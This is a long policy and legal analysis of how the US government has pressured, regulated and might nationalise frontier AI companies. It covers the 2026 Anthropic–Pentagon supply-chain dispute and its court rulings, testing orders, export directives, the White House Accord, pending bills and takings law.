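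Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, told officials on 9 January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

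Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The following afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and went much further, barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Both men gave the department up to six months to stop using Claude.

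Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The department's case

The department mainly argues that democratic institutions, rather than companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress passes the laws on war and surveillance, an elected president commands the armed forces, and courts can review what they do. Voters can't remove a chief executive whose company adds its own prohibitions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*,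 the department's spokesman denied any interest in the forbidden uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By the department's argument about who decides, it would have objected to a supplier's veto even over something it never planned to do.

There is also a practical argument that commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer who needs an answer in two minutes can't wait for a company's lawyers. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it. In *AFPI Responds to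 Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

Finally, the department said it could no longer trust the supplier. Nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so a company that disapproved of a mission could train the next version to fail at it.

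The democratic and practical arguments are good reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by saying that the case is not about forcing the department to do business with the company. But the department needed the argument about trust to justify declaring Anthropic a security risk.

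The democratic argument also has a gap, because an "all lawful uses" clause lets the executive branch decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may take years to rule otherwise. A supplier's limits would take effect sooner, though they are not a democratic solution. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on military AI, which would address both the department's complaint about unelected company executives and Anthropic's complaint about outdated rules.

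### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
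| First decision | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: illegal | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Department staff had prepared the entire risk assessment, a four-page memo, within one business day of Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract, although regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. The department later dropped that claim, and the court found it undisputed that the company could not do so. Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to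 stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because one treated Anthropic as essential and the other as dangerous. The two are not quite opposites, since a supplier can be both valuable and unreliable, and its unreliability matters more the more an army needs it. But if the department really feared sabotage, using the Act would have made little sense, because it would have forced a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software.

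In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao treated the case as a contract dispute. In their opinion, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The department had still given it a large contract, and acted against it only when negotiations failed. The majority concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing the clause, not for its speech.

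Both courts relied on the timing of events, but Amodei's statement of 26 February both publicly criticised the department and refused to sign, so punishment the next day fits either explanation. The breadth of the first bans favours Lin's reading, because a buyer who only wants another supplier has no reason to ban a missile manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department. The Washington court judged a narrower measure, which keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain.

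The courts also disagreed about what makes a supplier risky. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses that officials considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is about future versions, so it does not conflict with the finding that Anthropic can't change a model already in use. However, the department tests every new version before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden change.

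The majority's reading of the 2018 act could affect every supplier. The act covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this requires hostile intent, but the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning and looked only at what Anthropic does, not why. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who warned that any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would now count as a certain risk. CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, sees this as a way to pressure suppliers over ordinary licence terms. If the ruling stands, a company that writes a limit into a contract may give the department grounds to exclude it.

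On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

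Unless the full court intervenes, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department. After Lin's ruling, other federal agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it in their other work.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The extracts OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes, but also address the two issues on which Anthropic had refused to compromise. The department may not let OpenAI's models direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a promise not to intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, where it can run its own safety filters.

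OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it relies on the department's policy, which does not forbid autonomous weapons. The policy requires senior officials to review some of them and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that passed the review could therefore comply with OpenAI's terms and still break Anthropic's. OpenAI says the department can't loosen the limit later by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The added promise on surveillance is closer to what Anthropic wanted, though much depends on how "intentionally" is interpreted. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater".

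Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the department's standard for classified systems a few days before the ultimatum. In April, Google agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. Its contract reportedly discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to block a lawful operation. Some of the rivals' contracts therefore cover the same subjects but give the companies less power to refuse.

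### Did competition protect Anthropic?

Competition among AI companies mainly helped the department. Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement showed the same day that he could replace it. The six-month transition suggests that switching was somewhat difficult, but the department could reject Anthropic's limits and still have advanced AI.

Competition may still have protected Anthropic from the worse outcome of being forced to supply its model. A government that can buy a similar model elsewhere has less reason to compel an unwilling company. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the department would have had to accept its terms or compel it, perhaps by testing the Defense Production Act in court.

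The two limits themselves were less successful. Different suppliers can offer a government different rules, but Hegseth's January instruction called for the same clause in every contract. The punishment also gave other companies a reason to accept the clause. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the case would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Anthropic could keep its own model out of certain uses but could not stop the department from looking for a more willing supplier.

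Anthropic got better protection from the courts and from its next model. Lin suspended the bans 17 days after the company sued. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, and news reports that month said the NSA and NASA had begun using it. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which was then defending its designation of Anthropic in court. Officials evidently wanted a capability they could not easily get elsewhere. That strengthened Anthropic's position, but it also gives the government more reason to compel the company in the next dispute.

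## Control through security rules and testing before release

If a model is useful to the NSA, foreign intelligence services will want it too. The company that built it cannot keep them out without the government's help, which can come with conditions on who works on the model and who uses it. Testing before release can also lead to government control, because officials who at first only ask to examine a model may end up deciding when customers get it.

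### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They also defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker each would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
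| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a hostile insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading intelligence service on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

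A company can do much of the early work alone. Nevo and colleagues advise it to gather all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, let fewer people access them, and guard against its own staff as well as outsiders. But in 2024 they thought that no company could yet reach the fifth security level, and that doing so would probably require help from the security agencies.

### Clearances, guarded sites and intelligence

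That help would begin with the staff, because an intelligence service can bribe or threaten an engineer more easily than it can break good encryption. A security clearance is the government's decision to trust a person with secrets. The employer sponsors the application, the employee lists foreign contacts, debts and past drug use, investigators check the answers, and an official decides. AI staff now need clearances only for classified work. If the government required them for all work on a frontier model, as it does in *AI 2027*, officials would decide who could work on it.

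A researcher denied a clearance would have little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for a denial, and lower courts have mostly held that they cannot either. Foreigners cannot normally get a clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have become citizens, but under a strict clearance rule the companies would still lose many of their best people.

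Officials can also use clearances to settle arguments about policy. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He lost his role in nuclear policy, although the commission's review board had found him loyal. The energy secretary cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

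Clearance rules affect management too. A company that does classified work needs its own security clearance, its most senior manager must also hold one, and directors without a clearance must stay out of classified business. If the government classified a company's newest model, an uncleared director could not know enough about it to vote on its release.

The second requirement is a guarded site. To stop a top-priority operation to steal a model's weights, a company would probably have to keep them on an isolated network, in a building where guards search what people carry in and out. A model on an isolated network cannot answer customers over the internet, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might keep its newest model inside and sell an older one. If the government ran the site, it would have a strong claim to decide when a model was old enough to leave.

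Finally, a company needs to know who is planning to attack it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence among the things that no private company can replicate. Suppose an official tells a company that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers, but can't reveal how the government knows. The company can't check the warning, but it will probably take the engineer off the project, trusting the official's judgement about its own staff.

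According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June that tells the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The research service suggests that this help could involve shared information, joint testing and technical support.

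A government can protect a company without directing its work. American agencies warn banks about foreign hackers without deciding which loans the banks make. A government could likewise require a company to withstand a simulated attack at RAND's fourth security level, and let it choose its own staff and methods. This approach is less convincing at the fifth level, where the company couldn't meet the requirement without the government's people.

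### China's travel limits

Chinese officials have reportedly restricted AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported in March 2025 that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many people the limits cover.

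Travel limits and security clearances restrict where researchers can go and what they can see, but not what they build. But researchers who can't leave the country have fewer possible employers, which makes it harder for them to quit and so weakens one restraint on a government that wants tighter control of a project. The United States has worried more about foreigners gaining access to American technology than about researchers leaving, and in June 2026 it acted on that concern with unusual force.

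### Testing without a veto

The first American testing agreements gave officials information but no power to stop a release. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests or include every frontier developer.

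Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would check their models for risks such as cyberattacks and misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases but expected the reviews to influence how and when models came out.

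### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April persuaded the White House to plan a more formal arrangement. An early outline of the executive order gave the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation, and the final order gives the government 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

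A rough calculation shows why the companies cared. If a model leads the market for six months, a 90-day wait uses up half of its lead and a 30-day wait uses up a sixth. (The cost is lower if officials do their tests while the company is still preparing the launch.)

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It concerns "covered frontier models", which it defines by how well they can carry out cyber operations rather than by size or general ability. Agencies develop classified benchmarks to measure this, and the director of the NSA decides what score makes a model "covered". The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others.

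A developer can then do three things under a voluntary framework:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

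The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners. If the public launch comes later, officials could first see the model more than 30 days before that launch.

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to design all this. NIST, which had made the earlier testing agreements, only had to be consulted through the commerce secretary. The NSA, an intelligence agency, therefore took over the most important judgement from NIST, a civilian standards body.

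The order binds those agencies but not the companies. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. It also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 45 days. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, warned that developers could do little to challenge a finding that their model was covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

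Commentators disagreed mainly about whether the order was sufficient or only a first step. An expert at the IAPS welcomed the benchmarks and closer coordination as steps toward managing security risks more systematically. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery it created. The Congressional Research Service thought developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

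### The June directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a release using export controls rather than the order. Anthropic received a directive that barred every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

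Export law can apply inside the country because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as an export. The directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

The letter did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a *jailbreak* (a way around the model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The government has not published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders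 have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

Anthropic also had few ways to appeal. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company can make only narrower arguments, such as constitutional ones.

OpenAI, the next company to launch a major model, was more careful. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". Twelve days later the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as proof that the "voluntary" scheme had become a licensing system in practice.

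The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and fierce critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center's description fits the summer's events better than it fits the order. OpenAI may have complied because it feared being treated like Anthropic, because it shared the government's concern, or because it thought good relations were worth a 12-day wait. Whatever its reason, OpenAI had planned an open launch and waited until officials agreed to one.

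The government then kept its rules secret. On 4 August the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers were unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A start-up that was not included can't easily prepare for a test it has never seen. In September a coalition asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

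### The White House Accord

Trump's next agreement with the companies was public and asked them to police themselves. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not.

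The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and form a board committee to consider the internal and external auditors' findings. The agreement leaves open whether Congress should later make these steps law. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei signed it for Anthropic but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

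The design closely resembles the rules for company accounts that Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud. Those rules also rely on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, but under them a public body inspects the accounting firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord carries no penalties, and no federal body inspects AI auditors. If an auditor reports that a model is dangerous, the company's directors decide what to do.

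The Accord gives the government no formal decision rights. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Accord did not name anyone to supervise it, but Trump said he soon would. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it with three others. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the Force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead, but Trump announced no specific powers for it and no oversight of it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups,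 religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

Clayton is also director of national intelligence, which may matter more than the powers the Force lacks. In that job he coordinates the intelligence agencies, and one of them, the NSA, decides which models the June order covers. He also knows the Accord's method well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company accounts.

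The Force's main known result so far is a timetable. On 3 December it met representatives of the six companies, including SpaceX, which owns xAI and now represents it. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until January to settle control standards and board reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI already had independent assessors working inside them, so they may find the December deadline easier to meet.

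Faisal writes that the companies and the Force agreed on the dates, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Force set them. The difference would matter if a company wanted more time. In a small example of drift, a promise with no date has become a deadline from a body led by the intelligence director, though missing it still carries no penalty.

### Who could block a model under the three bills

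Members of Congress have proposed giving the government a formal veto, but none of the three main proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors released an outline only on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

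| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can block it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government | The model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The model has not won the approval it needs before release |
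| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government safety standards |

The MONITOR Act differs from the others in what happens when officials do nothing. If the regulator has too few testers to review every model promptly, a licence requirement makes the unreviewed models wait, while a veto lets companies release them unless someone objects in time. A licence therefore protects the public better when the regulator is overworked, but it also lets officials delay a company without having to refuse it a licence.

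Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. This would close the gap that OpenBrain exploits in *AI 2027*.

The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues object that this is too slow given the pace of AI. Companies would face a further problem, because the secretary might be able to stop a model well before the rules meant to guide that decision are in place.

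For all three, appeals start with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as unlawful or arbitrary. Congress can rule this out, as it largely did for export controls. An appeal can be quick, as Anthropic's case before Judge Lin was. But a judge may hesitate longer over a model that officials call dangerous, and if a company wins after six months, its model may be out of date.

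### Saying no and saying what to build

A regulator that can keep a model off the market still leaves the company to choose its projects, staff and customers. An official who can decide what the company builds has more control, and can tell it, for example, to stop work on a medical model and train one for cyber operations. The table shows how much control each measure gives the government.

| Measure | Can officials say no? | Can they shape the work itself? |
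|---|---|---|
| Clearances for all model staff | Yes, to individual employees | They choose who may do it |
| China's reported travel limits | Yes, to journeys | No |
| Testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026 | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | They help choose who gets a model early |
| June export control directive | Yes, to foreign users and staff, and in practice to everyone | They decided who could work with two models |
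| White House Accord | No; company boards decide | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No announced power | No announced power |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Yes | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | They could limit the pace of development and require human oversight |

None of these measures lets an official order a company to build a particular model. But officials can come close if they can veto a model without giving reasons. If a company can finish only one of three models this year, and officials make clear that they will reject two of them, they have in effect chosen the third. If they must base each refusal on a published standard, they can steer the choice this way only when the other two models fail that standard.

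As written, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting the government direct AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A general limit on speed would still only forbid some development, but limits that differed between companies could decide which one leads. For example, if one company were allowed to double its training compute each year and a competitor to quadruple it, after two years the first could have 4 times its original compute and the second 16 times.

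Under the June order, officials also have a power beyond refusal, because they help choose the trusted partners that get the advantage of early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to its own party's national committee before an election but not to the other party's. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical, but secret rules would make them hard to detect.

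### Would public rules reduce the pressure?

Some critics of the current arrangements want the government to have a clearer legal power to stop a model. While complying with the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

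They argue that officials already stop releases, so a law would mostly change how officials do it. Under published rules, Anthropic would have known in June which test Fable had failed, and could have shown a judge that other models had failed it too. OpenAI could have refused a request that had no basis in the rules. Smaller developers would also benefit, because they could read the requirements without being invited to the White House.

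However, a new law would leave the Commerce Department with its export controls, and the Department of War could still threaten a supplier's contracts. A company that won its appeal under the new law might then receive another letter like the one in June. Published rules would reduce this pressure much more if Congress also made the new process the only way to stop a domestic release, except in a short emergency.

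Officials have good reason to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn from them what the government fears most. But officials can still publish the standard, the deadline and the right to a hearing. A US federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which concerned a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court ruled that the government could keep its classified evidence secret, but had to show the company the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to reply.

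## Full nationalisation: the law, the price and the historical record

Unlike giving a regulator a veto, full nationalisation takes an AI company from its owners. American law allows nationalisation if Congress agrees and the government pays the owners. In wartime, the government has taken over industries as large as the railways.

### Three legal routes

The most straightforward route is for Congress to pass a law taking the company and paying its owners. This would use *eminent domain*, the government's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent. The Constitution never names this power, but the Fifth Amendment implies it by requiring "just compensation" when the government takes private property. The Supreme Court first recognised the federal power in 1875, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), and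 judges have rarely questioned whether a taking serves the public. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Court even let a Connecticut city take homes for a private redevelopment scheme.

A national AI laboratory would pass this test easily. The plan in *AI 2027* to take data centres from some companies and give them to another might pass too, although the Court said in *Kelo* that it would be suspicious of one-off transfers between private owners.

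When the federal government takes land, it can claim possession as soon as it files a declaration in court and argue about the price later. Congress could create a similar procedure for taking a company's shares, data centres and model weights.

Just compensation normally means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Owners usually aren't entitled to more just because the government badly needs the property. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court let the government exclude from its payment for a tugboat the rise in tug prices that its own wartime demand had caused.

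Under Sanders's bill, the government would take half of each company's stock without paying for it. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this would plainly violate the Fifth Amendment. He thinks calling the transfer a tax doesn't change that, because the government would gain control of the companies as well as money. If the label were enough, he argues, the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in land-use rights. Courts have seldom treated a tax as a taking, so calling the transfer a tax may protect it more than Somin allows. But an ordinary tax lets the owner pay in cash and decide what to sell. Somin thinks the government would run less legal risk if it pressed companies to hand over shares, as it did with Intel.

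A second route is temporary seizure in wartime, in which the government runs the business and later returns it. The owners keep their title but lose control in the meantime, and the government must still compensate them. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that rent for the plant was not enough, because the company had also lost the use of its customer routes. An AI company that had to turn its customers away for a year would have a similar but much larger claim.

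To seize an AI company, the president needs a law that permits it, and few such laws are left. The seizure power in the Defense Production Act lapsed in the 1950s. A clause in the military draft law still lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. The clause was written for factories and mines, so an AI company would argue that it does not cover an AI model.

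The third route is regulation so strict that a court treats it as a taking. The government may not intend to take anything, and the owners have to sue to prove that a taking occurred. They usually bring such claims in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't stop the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government could therefore have control for years before it learned whether it owed compensation.

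### When a strict rule becomes a taking

Model weights probably count as property. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that companies have to protect them as trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights, and patents cover only some AI inventions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property under the Fifth Amendment.

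If a rule destroys all the economic value of a property, the government normally has to pay. If some value is left, judges apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), which has three parts:

1. How much value did the owner lose?
2. How far did the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested?
3. Was the government's action similar in character to an ordinary seizure of property?

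New York had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build a tower above the station. The Supreme Court ruled that the city owed them no compensation, partly because they could still use the station profitably.

The first part of the test depends on what counts as the property. Suppose officials permanently ban a model worth $100 billion, made by a company worth $1 trillion. The owner has lost everything if the property is the model, but only 10% if it is the company, in which case the owner will probably get no compensation. In *Penn Central* the Court considered the whole site and not just the air above the station, which suggests that a large company would find it hard to win.

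When a rule protects the public, the government may owe owners no compensation, even for very large losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court upheld a ban on brickmaking in a Los Angeles neighbourhood, although the owner said it had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. Musser notes that governments also have more freedom in emergencies. A ban on releasing a dangerous model would therefore be easier to defend than an order to hand its weights to a government laboratory, because the order looks much more like a seizure.

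The second part of the test favours companies that invested before the rules existed. In *Monsanto*, the company had a claim only for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy. If Congress passed a licensing law for frontier AI now, a company that trained a model in 2028 could hardly say it had invested without knowing the rules.

Congress can also reduce the legal risk by setting up a way to pay compensation. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and according to Musser it did so because the law provided no compensation. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first.

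AI companies have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general descriptions threatened any trade secret. The company appealed.

### Why Truman lost the steel mills

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States. The companies could keep paying dividends, but Sawyer had the power to set wages and working conditions.

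The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled in their favour by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He reasoned that Truman's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two laws did let the president take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The government called the procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief could take over mills at home to keep steel production going.

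The ruling protected Congress's powers more than the steel companies' property. Black wrote that Congress could have authorised the same seizure.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about how much a president may do in an emergency. Only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific legal authority for a seizure, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson thought that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent. When a president defies the will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb", Jackson wrote in a passage reprinted by Open Casebook.

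Jackson's approach would leave the seizure of an AI company open to argument. The government would say that Congress has never addressed the seizure of a frontier laboratory. The company would reply that Congress refused the power when it let the seizure clause of the Defense Production Act lapse. Under Black's approach, the company would win whichever of them was right about Congress.

A court victory might also help an AI company less than it helped the steelmakers, who got their mills back in less than eight weeks. Officials could copy a model's weights within hours, and if a judge later ordered them to delete the copies, the company would find it hard to verify that they had.

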